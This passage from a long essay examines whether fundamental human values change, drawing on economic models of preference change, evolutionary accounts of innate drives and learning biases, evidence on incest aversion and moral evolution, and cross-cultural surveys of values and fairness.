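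Ammann replies that people use "fundamental" in two senses. It can mean that a value is unlikely to change. Not wanting to be hungry is fundamental in this sense, and preferring one food to another is less so. Ammann accepts this sense, since some values can be harder to change than others without any of them being permanent. "Fundamental" can also mean that a value never changes and that every change in other values is a change in the means to it. Ammann notes that expected utility theory encourages this second idea because it treats any change in a real value as a mistake. Under that theory, the chocolate lover can be rational only if she never really valued the box.

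Ammann's main objection to this second idea is that it explains too much. If someone's liking for chocolates changes, a defender can say that she really valued tasty food, and if that changes too, that she really valued pleasure. The more general the supposed deep value, the less it predicts. Knowing that Garry wants pleasure doesn't help anyone guess whether he will take to jazz. Ammann adds that Garry's friend Harriet would be more likely to interest him in poetry by telling him what she finds marvellous in it than by calling it an effective strategy for pleasure. This is surely true, but it is a weaker objection, because an explanation can be correct even if hearing it would put Garry off poetry.

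The two examples are less alike than they seem. Anyone who knew about the chocolates could have predicted that the yellow box would lose its appeal once it was empty. To show that Garry values poetry only for what it brings him, someone would have to apply Kubala's test to it. Garry may have come to love poetry for its own sake, as the banker came to love the sea.

A defender might say that Garry valued poetry from the start in some latent form. Ammann answers with the example of a child who hates every kind of violence. The child might grow up to be a pacifist, or might decide that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep violence down. If the outcome depends on what the child reads and lives through, the early feeling doesn't determine the adult value, so the value is malleable. If the outcome was settled from the beginning, nobody could have known what it was, so calling it a latent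 value doesn't help predict it. Latent values may still exist, but they don't help explain how the child turned out.

Ammann's main argument starts from the limits of human minds. Nobody is born with a complete picture of the world, so people keep meeting situations they have never thought about, and they can't already have values about things they have no concept of. New contraceptives raised questions about sex, marriage and the position of women that many people had never faced, and artificial wombs may do the same for parenthood. Ammann concludes that forming a view about a genuinely new situation has to involve changing one's values.

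That conclusion is too strong, because a person can apply an old standard to a new case, just as someone who knows how to add can add two numbers she has never seen before. A strict utilitarian would judge artificial wombs by their effects on welfare and could keep the same deep value. But someone who cares about families and about women's freedom may find that these values leave several answers open, as with the father deciding about a job abroad. Ammann's argument works for cases of this second kind.

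The same argument also counts against Stigler and Becker's model. If appreciating music is one of the basic goods in a woman's utility function, she had a fixed taste for it before she had heard any. The function would also need to include every art form she might come to enjoy, even those nobody has invented yet. Stigler and Becker could avoid this by choosing a broader basic good, such as aesthetic pleasure, but the broader it is, the more it resembles Garry's pleasure.

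### Whether the claim can be refuted

No change in behaviour can refute the bare claim that some constant value lies behind it. Suppose Anna eats meat until she is thirty and then becomes a vegetarian. Her behaviour fits the absurd claim that she always had one desire, to eat meat before thirty and vegetables afterwards. It fits equally well the more sensible claim that she always wanted to avoid harming creatures that matter, and then learned that pigs matter. It also fits the claim that she came to care about pigs.

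People also redescribe one another's values this way in conversation. On Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson says that he used to want the usual marks of status and now cares about them less. Callard replies that Hanson still cares about them, but only as a reward for something good.

The editor of the *American Economic Review* raised a similar problem before publishing Stigler and Becker's paper. In a letter that Craig Freedman reprints in a 2016 chapter also called *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the editor complained that the sections on addiction, habits and fads didn't seem to produce any refutable hypotheses. This is a little unfair to the published version, in which Stigler and Becker predict that higher prices will cut consumption a lot for beneficially addictive goods, like music, and only a little for harmfully addictive ones, like heroin. Suppose people had listened to more music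 over the years but barely cut back when concerts became permanently more expensive. Growing skill with constant tastes couldn't explain the increase, because with inelastic demand it would have made them listen less. But this finding would refute only the music model, and a defender of constant tastes could build another.

In *Preference Change* (2023), Strohmaier and Messerli look at what causes preferences to change. Heroin alters the brain, on which preferences presumably depend, so it would be surprising if heavy use left all of a person's fundamental preferences untouched. They expect growing up and pregnancy can have similar effects. Stigler and Becker give no reason to think otherwise. This is a good argument against assuming that deep values never change, though it doesn't identify which values a given drug or stage of life affects.

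Strohmaier and Messerli also point out that new information can change a fundamental preference without giving a reason to change it. They describe someone who has always been outgoing but stops enjoying company after getting a letter saying that a loved one has died. This person has learned a new fact, but not one about whether parties are a good means to something else. So a value that changes after a change in beliefs may not have been a subgoal.

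Richard Bradley, a philosopher of economics, sets out the formal difference between the two sides in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2008). He compares a model in which only a person's information changes, one in which her prior beliefs can change too, and one in which her fundamental desires can also change. The last is the most flexible, so it would not be surprising if it fitted people's choices best. Its defenders have to show that the extra flexibility improves predictions. Defenders of constant desires may also need to invent changes in belief that are just as convenient as the changes in taste they want to avoid. Strohmaier and Messerli believe that fundamental preferences change, but they admit that people on their own side can be too quick to say so. For example, someone who attributed every new fashion to a change in taste might never notice the role of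 social distinction.

To make the claim testable, a defender has to name the deep value in advance and find evidence of it apart from the change it is supposed to explain. If the wish for respect is the deep value, a man who supports gay marriage to please his friends should be less likely to vote for it in a secret ballot than in a public one. His support should fade if he moves to a town where people despise it, or if he finds an easier way to earn the same respect. If he goes on defending it for years, even though he loses friends and a promotion over it, that is evidence against the hypothesis. The defender can always reply that the man wants the respect of his old friends, or of God, or of himself. But each such reply makes it harder to say what the man would have done if the hypothesis were false.

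Stigler and Becker's account of fashion does better by this standard. If people follow fashion for social distinction, fashion should affect short-lived goods that other people see. Fashions do change faster in furniture than in houses, and nobody follows fashion in car pistons. A liking for new sights would also explain some of this, since drivers don't see their pistons either. But only the distinction explanation predicts that people will lose interest in a stylish jacket if nobody else will see it.

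Even a clear success of this kind would cover only one change. Showing that people buy jackets to gain distinction doesn't show that they will always want distinction, or that Anna's concern for pigs is also a strategy.

### When different features start to matter

In *Where do preferences come from?* (2010), the economist Franz Dietrich and the philosopher Christian List propose a model in which preferences can change without new information while something underneath them stays constant. In their model, people choosing between options focus on some features, which they call "motivationally salient", and ignore others. Someone who has had gallstones, for example, may start choosing food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich.

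In the model, each person has a fixed ranking of combinations of features, which Dietrich and List call a weighing relation. If M is the set of features that are salient to a person at the moment, then she likes option x at least as much as option y when:

{features in M that x has} ≥ {features in M that y has}

In Dietrich and List's example, a person chooses between cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. The person's fixed ranking puts sweet and healthy together first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. If both features are salient, the person prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet, unhealthy one. If only sweetness is salient, the person prefers the sweet one, even though the cakes are the same and the person has learned nothing new about them.

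Dietrich and List doubt that defenders of constant preferences can generally explain this as learning. Learning tends to rule possibilities out for good, yet people switch back and forth between preferences as their surroundings change. A person who responds to information in the standard way must also have given some probability to every relevant outcome beforehand, so they can't have been unaware of any. And a man fighting an alcohol addiction may refuse to enter a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him, even though he doesn't expect to learn anything new about it. Dietrich and List's earlier paper, *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2009), presents a related model that allows for changes caused by experience or psychology rather than information.

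Their model could also become unfalsifiable if they could choose the salient features after seeing what someone did. They avoid this by adding assumptions that experiments can test. For instance, if a person can focus on at most three features at once, she can sort options into at most 2³ = 8 levels, so someone who consistently sorted them into nine would disprove the assumption.

None of this refutes the claim that deep values are constant. Dietrich and List accept that one could call the weighing relation a stable preference over options as the person perceives them, and say that psychologists may have to decide which description is better. The claim also depends on what valuing is. Suppose a man who used to give to famine relief stops noticing other people's hunger. His weighing relation might still rank feeding the hungry highly, but he no longer feels or does anything about hunger. Whether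 he still values feeding the hungry depends, as with Barak, on the choice between the surface-account and the layer-account.

The weighing relation also has to rank every feature a person will ever notice, including those she has no concept of yet, so Ammann's argument about new situations applies here too. Dietrich and List say that people must acquire a weighing relation but don't explain how.

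## How natural selection could build values into a mind

Dietrich and List leave open where a person's underlying ranking comes from. People who think deep values never change often answer that it comes from natural selection. But genes influence which proteins a body makes and when, and it isn't obvious how that could make anyone care about her children or about fairness.

Genes can shape values indirectly, through innate drives and learning biases. Suppose a gene variant made ripe fruit taste slightly sweeter to some human ancestors. They ate more of it, survived a little more often and left more children, so the variant spread. In each child who inherited it, the variant changed how the tongue and brain developed. The result was an innate drive, which is a motivating signal that develops without teaching, like hunger or the wish for company. Children also inherit learning biases, which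 make some lessons easier to learn than others. A man who gets sick after eating an oyster may avoid oysters for years, but if he gets a headache at the cinema, he will seldom avoid films afterward. Learned values then build on these drives and biases. A girl who likes sweetness might come to love her grandmother's plum jam, and later think it important that somebody in the family still makes it.

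Selection changes only which gene variants are common. What the girl ends up valuing also depends on what she meets while growing up.

A trait's evolutionary function is the effect on survival and reproduction that explains why selection favoured it. This can be quite different from what an individual with the trait wants. Sexual desire spread because it led to children, but many couples who have sex take care to avoid having them.

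### Why people don't just want descendants

If selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, it may seem odd that having descendants isn't people's only deep value, with everything else a means to it. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why people care about food for its own sake. In slides for the paper, they list food, prestige, body temperature, sex, effort and a good view among people's innate concerns, and note that people sacrifice offspring for such things.

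Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, explain inborn likings as a way to combine two kinds of information. Over many generations, selection can favour a liking for foods that lead to healthy children, though nobody could discover in one lifetime which foods those are. But only the individual can see where the food is today. They compare selection to the owner of a firm, who can't supervise the manager's daily decisions and so designs a pay scheme that makes the manager want the right results. The inborn likings correspond to the pay scheme.

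Offspring would make a poor reward to learn from, because there are too few of them. In Robson and Robalino's example, a creature that reproduces without a mate must choose between option A, which gives it one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, and option B, which reverses these chances. The creature tries each once and then sticks with whichever produced more, choosing at random if they tie. It settles on A with probability 4/9 + ½ × 4/9 = 2/3, so a third of such creatures settle on B. A creature born preferring A always chooses it and averages 5/3 offspring, compared with 14/9 for those that choose by experiment. The difference is only 7%, but after ten generations its line will be about twice as large as theirs.

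A creature that understood the world perfectly wouldn't need such likings, as Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show. In their model, a person decides whether to accept an option, such as eating some food. She will survive to reproduce with probability p if she eats and q if she doesn't. She gets unreliable signals about both, and has to use the same rule to turn every signal into an estimate. Surviving is worth 1 to her, and the act of eating gives her an extra utility y. If δ is her estimate of p − q, she eats when y + δ > 0. The value of y that gives her the best chance of surviving satisfies:

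E(p − q | δ = −y) = 0

She should therefore be undecided exactly when the true chances are, on average, equal. If her estimates are right in those cases, the best y is zero, and she would eat only because she understood that eating keeps people alive.

In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, the person knows p exactly. Her true chance of surviving without the food is always 1/3, but her guess is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Her average guess is 1/2, which is too high, so she refuses food too often. When her estimated difference is t, the true difference averages 1/6 + t/2, which is zero when t = −1/3. The best y is therefore 1/3, a liking for eating a third as strong as her wish to survive.

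The strength of a liking thus reflects what people don't understand about an act's consequences, not how useful the act is. Samuelson and Swinkels say that people who like sex and know what leads to it need no separate liking for courtship. They also explain temptation this way. People may judge the dangers of a hunting trip fairly well but misjudge the danger of passing up a steak in front of them when a famine could come next year. Selection could then favour people who feel worse about leaving a steak they can see. That would explain why cashews are harder to resist on the table than in the pantry, even though seeing them gives people no new information about cashews.

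People evolved to like eating because it helped their ancestors reproduce, but a person can value it for its own sake. Allport's sailor turned a means into an end during his own life, whereas the liking for eating did not begin with anyone eating in order to reproduce.

These models describe what selection would favour if it reached the best design available, and they don't identify which likings people are actually born with. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, complains that Robson's scenarios for hard-wired utility functions ignore useful distinctions from other evolutionary work. Robson and Robalino describe some direct evidence that brains contain something like a utility signal. In one experiment, two monkeys chose between gambles for juice. When the monkeys then received juice unexpectedly, the firing rates of their dopamine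 neurons closely matched the utilities that the experimenters had worked out from their choices. This supports an inborn signal for juice but provides little evidence about whether people are born valuing honesty.

### Why satisfaction would fade

People get used to good fortune and compare themselves with their neighbours. Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, argue that selection would favour both habits. They assume that happiness has a lower and an upper limit, which they set at 0 and 1, because a brain can produce only so much of it. They also assume that a person can't tell two actions apart if the happiness she expects from them differs by less than some small amount.

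A woman gathering fruit would hardly feel the difference between ten kilos and eleven if her happiness rose gradually from an empty basket to a ton of fruit. Rayo and Becker show that the most useful happiness function instead rises all at once, at the amount she can expect to gather if she does her best. Her happiness is 1 if she reaches that amount and 0 if she doesn't. In their model, the curve is smoother if extreme feelings strain the body.

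This reference point has to move as her prospects change. If good or bad luck tends to last, yesterday's harvest is the best guide to what she can achieve today. If the weather affects everyone alike, her neighbours' harvests are informative too. When both are true, the reference point is:

today's reference point = her harvest yesterday + the change in her neighbours' average since yesterday

If she gathered 10 kilos yesterday and her neighbours' average has risen from 8 to 11, she needs 13 to be pleased. If their average then stays at 11, it stops affecting her, so she also gets used to other people's success.

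Robson and Robalino simulated a similar process over 100,000 periods. When they permanently improved the rewards on offer, average utility rose sharply and then fell back to its original level. They connect this result with a study by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, who found that students in Michigan and Los Angeles were about equally satisfied with their lives, though the Michigan students expected the Californians to be happier.

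A person can still value what she has after her satisfaction with it fades. A violinist may be no happier a year after a promotion than she was before it, and still dread losing the post. Dewey suggested that people test their values by acting on them and seeing whether they like the results. Fading satisfaction complicates this test because, if Rayo and Becker are right, the pleasure will wear off even when the value is a good one.

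### Whether genes can specify what a value is about

The economic models assume that selection can attach utility to things like food. It may be much harder to attach utility to cheating or death, because people have to learn those concepts. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that genes can't directly specify values about such concepts. Turner thinks the cortex probably starts out close to random, so genes don't determine which neurons will later represent death, and they can't build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes the person afraid. Turner compares this to writing a program that finds the concept "tree" inside an AI system before anyone has trained the system.

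Genes can build circuits that respond to the senses, since they determine where the nerve cells of the eye will be. Turner accepts that people could be born with a detector for cute faces that triggers a feeling of reward. But a detector for thoughts about other people would have to be connected to the part of the brain where those thoughts occur. People who are blind from birth use parts of the brain very differently from sighted people, yet they also care about others. Turner concludes that concern for other people probably grows out of simpler rewards and learning. He estimated a 4% chance that genes directly access several interesting mental events, raised it to 8% after a conversation with another researcher, and later lowered it to 3%.

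According to a comment on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of this line of thought, the inherited reward system must be far simpler than the full list of things an adult wants, because humans have about 25,000 genes and roughly 100 trillion synapses. This rules out a gene for every desire, but a short list of inherited rules could still lead most people to similar desires.

Several replies to Turner's essay on the forum LessWrong describe such rules. One gives the example of a newly hatched chick, which follows almost any large thing that moves nearby. That is usually its mother, and the chick soon learns to recognise her in particular, so a crude inherited cue leads to a much more precise attachment. If the first large thing it sees is a human, it may follow the human instead. Another reply says that people may inherit a tendency to pay extra attention to snake-like shapes,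 which makes it easier to learn to fear snakes, rather than inheriting the fear itself.

A further reply is that animals had systems for handling hunger and danger long before they had a large cortex. On this view, the cortex learned partly by predicting signals from these older systems, so its concepts were connected to them from the start. For example, just thinking about an armed stranger can make a person's heart race. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed the older systems, but asked what evidence there was that they give genes access to abstract concepts. He also asked what simple cue could stand in for a thought like "someone is cheating me". Nobody in the exchange gave a convincing answer to either question.

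Turner seems right that genes don't specify a value about justice in advance. But the chick shows that a creature can reliably acquire an attachment that its genes don't specify. If human values form this way, many of them could be nearly universal under normal conditions and still develop differently when those conditions change.

### People who grow up together

Avoiding incest is a good test of this idea, because genes can't encode in advance who someone's brother is. The Finnish scholar Edvard Westermarck proposed in 1891 that people lose sexual interest in anyone they live closely with in early childhood, and often find the idea of sex with them repellent. These childhood companions are nearly always siblings, so the evolutionary function of this learning bias would be to prevent inbreeding, which makes birth defects more likely. The person herself feels only that she doesn't want to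 sleep with someone she grew up with.

Some Taiwanese families used to adopt a baby girl as a future wife for their son and raise the two together. *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (Cofnas, 2020) reviews the anthropologist Arthur Wolf's evidence that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than others. Wolf found no sign of sexual dissatisfaction when the husband was at least nine years older. This fits Westermarck's idea, which requires the two to have been small children together. It is hard to explain by families treating adopted brides badly, since there is no obvious reason why bad treatment would have depended on the husband's age.

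The other famous evidence comes from Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements that raised children from birth in groups of about 15. The children ate, slept and showered together, and saw their parents for at most three hours a day. Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people raised this way and found only 14 within a peer group. None of those 14 couples had spent all of their first six years together. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a peer group contained only seven or eight people of the opposite sex and kibbutz members could meet partners elsewhere.

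Later interviews by Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai weaken the kibbutz evidence further. A third of the former kibbutz children they interviewed reported strong attraction to at least one member of their group, and another 20% reported moderate attraction. Nearly half were indifferent, and hardly anyone felt aversion. Many said their group had frowned on romances between members, or that they had feared embarrassment. So the absence of marriages doesn't show that growing up together made them averse to one another.

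Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides tested the mechanism more directly in *The Architecture of Human Kin Detection* (2007), using a survey of about 600 people about their siblings. They identified two cues that children use to recognize siblings. An older child can see her mother caring for a newborn, which is strong evidence that the baby is her sibling. A younger child can't have seen this, so he has to rely on how long the two have lived together. Among people who hadn't seen their mother caring for a sibling as a newborn, those who had lived with the sibling for longer did more to help them and found the thought of sex with them more disgusting. The time spent living together mattered much less for people who had seen it.

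One would expect this pattern if people rely on a second cue only when a better one is missing. A long childhood together could also make siblings closer in ordinary ways, which might explain the help but explains the disgust less naturally. Together with the Taiwanese marriages, the study makes an inherited learning bias likely, though the kibbutz interviews suggest that the bias isn't strong enough to make aversion inevitable.

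### From an aversion to a moral rule

Most people don't just avoid sleeping with their own siblings. They think it wrong for anyone to do so. Scott Alexander, in *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics*, offers a general account of how feelings harden into principles. People need to solve problems that they don't understand well enough to reason through, and instincts and customs give them rough rules instead. They feel these rules as emotions, then explain the emotions by some quality in the world, and may end up valuing that quality even where the original problem has gone away. Two of his examples look like this:

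| Step | Punishment | Nature |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reasoning | Working out what deters crime | Working out which land has more food |
| Emotion | Anger at someone who wrongs you | Contentment among plants, gloom among concrete |
| Supposed quality | Justice, which a crime puts out of balance | "Nature" |
| Endorsed value | Wrongdoers should suffer, even if it deters nobody | People should preserve wild places, even if nobody benefits |

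Alexander thinks people disagree about values partly because they stop at different steps. He knows he can't catch HIV by touching a bloodstained chair, but he would still hesitate. He calls this silly and doesn't try to justify it, while someone else with the same feeling might build a moral view about purity on it. So a person can have an evolved aversion without making it one of her values. Alexander says that concern for suffering may also have begun as a rough rule, useful for winning friends and getting help in return. These histories are guesses, and he attributes some of the rules to culture rather than genes.

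Alexander's steps don't explain why a feeling about one's own life should become a demand on everyone else. Cofnas raises this objection against Westermarck, who believed that an aversion to sex with siblings gave rise to the incest taboo. The philosopher Bernard Williams had pointed out that the aversion is to people one grew up with, while the taboo is about siblings. Wolf added that the aversion concerns only a person's own conduct. If hardly anyone wants to sleep with a sibling, it is unclear why a society would need to forbid it. Strong desires can also lead to rules against acting on them. For example, parents want to favour their own children, and many societies have rules against nepotism.

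Imagining other people's incest may disgust us, but Cofnas finds little support for the idea that this disgust makes us condemn it. In one experiment, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at an ordinary word, then used the word in a story about a harmless student representative. The average rating of wrongness rose from 2.7 to 14 on a 100-point scale, which is still close to "not wrong at all".

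Lieberman and a colleague, Thalma Lobel, looked for the link among people raised on kibbutzim. In their first survey, people who had lived with their peers for longer were no more likely to think sex between peers wrong. In the second, people ranked ten acts from most to least wrong. Those who had lived with their peers for longer ranked sex between classmates as somewhat worse, with a correlation of −0.34, and their own aversion accounted for the link. Cofnas calls this effect very small, which seems to understate the correlation, but the average rankings support him. Sex between classmates had an average rank of 8.86, so people thought it less wrong than speeding, at 6.66, and much less wrong than sex between a brother and sister, at 3.76. Growing up together may have made some people a little more disapproving, but it didn't produce anything like the incest taboo.

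The 2007 study is harder for Cofnas to dismiss, because the same two cues also predicted how strongly people objected to incest between other people's siblings. But everyone in the study had grown up in a culture that already had the taboo, so aversion might strengthen a learned rule without being able to create one.

People might also have made the rule against incest because they noticed what inbreeding does to children. The anthropologist William Durham searched records of 60 cultures and found 40 that expected some bad consequence from incest. In 20 of those, people said it produced unhealthy offspring. This motive more easily explains why the rule applies to everyone, since a small community has to help care for a disabled child whoever the parents are. It can't fully explain the rule either, because marriage between siblings was common in Roman Egypt for at least two and a half centuries.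 Cofnas concludes that biology affects moral rules mainly by shaping the ordinary desires of the people who make and enforce them.

### When selection favours moral preferences

Selection might still favour moral motives directly if they helped the people who had them. Suppose two people can each cooperate or cheat, with the results measured in units of reproductive success. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each person does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so a moral preference for cooperating looks like a handicap.

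The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull show that this changes when people tend to meet others with the same preferences, as relatives do. Their model favours people who give some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as they do, an idea they trace to the philosopher Immanuel Kant. Such a person maximises:

(1 − k) × her actual payoff + k × her payoff if the other person did the same as she does

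With these payoffs, she cooperates whenever k is above 1/3. If her partner cooperates and k is 1/2, for example, cooperating is worth 3 to her, and cheating is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5. In Alger and Weibull's model, the stable value of k equals the extra chance that someone with a rare preference will meet another person who shares it. This extra chance is 1/2 between siblings and zero when people meet at random, in which case selection favors selfishness if people also can't observe each other's preferences.

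Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, report two criticisms of this result. The result may not hold if the tendency to meet similar people can itself evolve, and ordinary altruism may do as well or better if people can choose between actions at random.

Avataneo and colleagues instead assume, in their main model, that people meet at random but can see what their partners value. Each person adds moral bonuses to the real payoffs and acts on the total, while selection depends only on the real payoffs. The bonuses represent care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the five principles that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues find behind moral judgments. A principle is stable if a few newcomers with other preferences can't do better than the people who hold it. Each of the five is stable in some games, and every game has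 at least two stable principles, so people with different moral outlooks can coexist. Two principles, either fairness and sanctity or care and loyalty, are enough to produce nearly all the stable behaviour.

They also study "moral overdrive", in which morality completely outweighs the real payoffs. Each of the five principles can survive in this extreme form in at least one game, but never in a game where it makes people better off than they would be without it. Overdrive can fail in the cooperation game, for example, if fair-minded people get a bonus of 100 when both sides cooperate. They will then cooperate even with someone who does so only 2% of the time, because the rare success is worth so much to them. That person's real payoff averages 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 4 = 3.98, compared with 3 each when two fair-minded people meet, so cheats spread. An enormous bonus can be harmless in a game where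 cooperating is already the best response to a cooperator, but people could cooperate in that game without it.

If this is right, selection among individuals would favour moral motives that help people cooperate, provided those motives don't outweigh all others. Such selection would not easily explain someone who refuses to lie even to save her own life. But the model greatly simplifies morality. In it, "authority" means only wanting to do better than the other person, and Avataneo and colleagues admit that this leaves out respect for a hierarchy. The mathematics also doesn't require genes, because the same preferences could spread through people copying those who do well.

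### Drives, learning biases and the content of values

The case for evolved drives is strong. Dopamine, which helps direct learning and wanting, occurs in fruit flies and sea snails, and Robson and Robalino cite evidence that the opioid receptors involved in pleasure are at least 450 million years old. But some ancient drives, such as the taste for sugar, are not deep values.

Learning biases matter more for deep values, because they can steer people towards particular attachments. A parent's love is probably an example. Most people come to love a baby by caring for it, and for most of human history the baby was usually their own. But adoptive parents can love a child just as deeply while knowing the child carries none of their genes. Selection seems to have made it easy for people to love a child they look after, without fixing which child or requiring them to believe the child is biologically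 theirs.

It is much less clear that selection could fix the content of an abstract value, such as the belief that everyone has equal rights. Avataneo and colleagues mention evidence that newborns cry when they hear other babies crying, and that five-month-olds prefer an adult who helped a puppet to one who hindered it. These findings suggest that sympathy and a liking for helpers start very early, although five-month-olds have had some time to learn. But liking a helper is very different from thinking that everyone ought to help, or that strangers deserve help as much as one's own family. People who hold those views may have started from the same feelings as people who don't.

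## What is constant in human values and what varies

If people everywhere inherit similar drives and learning biases, some values should appear in every society. Researchers have looked for such values by asking people what matters to them, reading accounts of what societies praise, and watching what people do with money. People look much more alike on some of these measures than on others.

### What people say matters most

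The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorts values into ten types, according to the goal each one expresses. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared how people in 63 nations rated them. Participants scored several dozen single values, such as honesty or wealth, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Schwartz and Bardi had samples of the general population from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and about 19,000 students from 54. On average, the three groups ranked the ten types in nearly the same order:

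| Value type | Goal | General population | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one knows | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 2= | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | 2= | 3 | 3 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | 6 | 6 | 4 |
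| Hedonism | Pleasure | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | Status and control over others | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Schwartz and Bardi also correlated each nation's ratings with the average of the other nations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the nation's ten scores rose and fell exactly in step with the average. The mean correlation for the 13 general samples was 0.92, and even the lowest, for Chile, was 0.80.

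These figures are high, but they leave room for a lot of disagreement. Teachers' and students' priorities correlate at 0.93, yet the two groups differ significantly on eight of the ten types. National averages also hide disagreement within countries. There was one large exception to the shared ranking: people in every black African sample, and students in Fiji and the Philippines, put conformity first and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. Some of these participants' answers didn't clearly separate the ten types, so poor measurement may explain part of the gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since the same alternative order kept appearing.

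Schwartz separately claims that values are related in a pattern, which *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* (Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues, 2025) describes as a circle. People who rate one value highly tend to rate its neighbours highly too, and to care less about the values on the opposite side. Power is next to achievement and opposite universalism, so someone who badly wants status usually cares less than average about equality. Two countries could rank the ten types of value in opposite orders and still have the same pattern of neighbours and opposites.

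Many people find it odd to rate abstract words, so Schwartz, Melech and colleagues used a questionnaire made up of short descriptions of people in *Extending the Cross-Cultural Validity of the Theory of Basic Human Values*. They found a similar circle of values in South Africa and Italy, and among Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14. Results from China have been less consistent, according to *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*.

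The circle may be the most constant finding in this field, but it is a pattern of trade-offs between values. Someone who spends her life gaining control over people can't also treat them all as equals, regardless of why she wants either. The two goals would probably conflict for any creatures that lived in groups and had both.

### What societies praise

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse looked at the morals of whole societies. They think morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory to predict seven kinds of behaviour that every society would consider good: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property.

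To test this, they collected 3,460 paragraphs about morality from anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies around the world. Two of them read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, checked the relevant ones. Of the resulting 962 judgments, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an anthropologist reported that people admired open theft because it showed the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk presented respect for property as good.

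Anthropologists didn't record all seven morals in every society. Respect for property came up in 54 of the 60 societies and helping family in 47, but fair division in only nine. Curry and colleagues attribute this largely to thin records, because they found more of the morals in societies that anthropologists had written more about. They also defined fairness narrowly, counting only cases where people divided something to settle or prevent a dispute and leaving out general praise for sharing, which was common.

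The score of 961 out of 962 is less surprising given how broad the categories are. The instructions for property included not stealing "from your group at least", so a society that honours cattle raids on its neighbours could still count as respecting property. Curry and colleagues also noticed that societies differed a great deal over who could own what, and that some allowed people to own other people. People who favour property rights might therefore still disagree about slavery.

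Morality may include much more than these seven. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom points out that people moralise about sex and the treatment of the dead, which seem to have little to do with cooperation. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban give the ban on killing cows in India as another example. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* also raises doubt about whether theories of universal morals cover everything non-Western societies care about.

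In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies. They compiled a dictionary for each of the seven morals, with words like "birthright" for property and "gallant" for heroism, and used a computer to count these words in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. The frequency of the words varied only slightly between regions, and between farmers, herders and hunter-gatherers.

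But counting words is a crude way to find morals. When Alfano and colleagues tried the method on paragraphs that people had coded by hand, it picked out 110 of the 138 that were about family values, along with 469 that weren't. Word counts also don't show whether a passage about bravery praises it.

The passages Alfano and colleagues checked by eye are more informative. According to one anthropologist, the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, and their heroes are healers. Another reports that Pashtun parents encourage children to steal from other houses, as a sign of self-reliance. Alfano and colleagues suggest that in cases like these one moral value competes with another. This explains the Pashtun case well, since the parents presumably don't want to be robbed themselves. It works less well for the !Kung, who seem to care very little about bravery in a fight.

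### What people do with money

People can say they admire generosity, in a questionnaire or to an anthropologist, without giving anything up. In the ultimatum game, their choices can lose them money. One player proposes how to split a sum with a second player. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

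The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues ran this game in 15 small-scale societies around the turn of the century. They found that offers varied far more than they do among university students, who usually offer 40 to 50%. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered about 26% on average and almost never refused a low offer. The whale hunters of Lamalera, in Indonesia, offered about 58%. Some Au and Gnau players in Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there puts a person in the giver's debt.

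A large offer isn't always generous. Suppose a woman expects people to refuse an offer of 20% half the time and never to refuse 50%. She can expect to keep 0.5 × 80 = 40% of the money if she offers 20%, and 50% if she offers half. She would split the money equally even if she were completely selfish. Refusals are better evidence of what people value, because the person who refuses gives up money.

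Curry and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that people in many cultures favour equal shares, while others cite them to show how much ideas of fairness vary. Both are right, since equal splits were common in some of the societies and unusual in others.

### Differences that have grown

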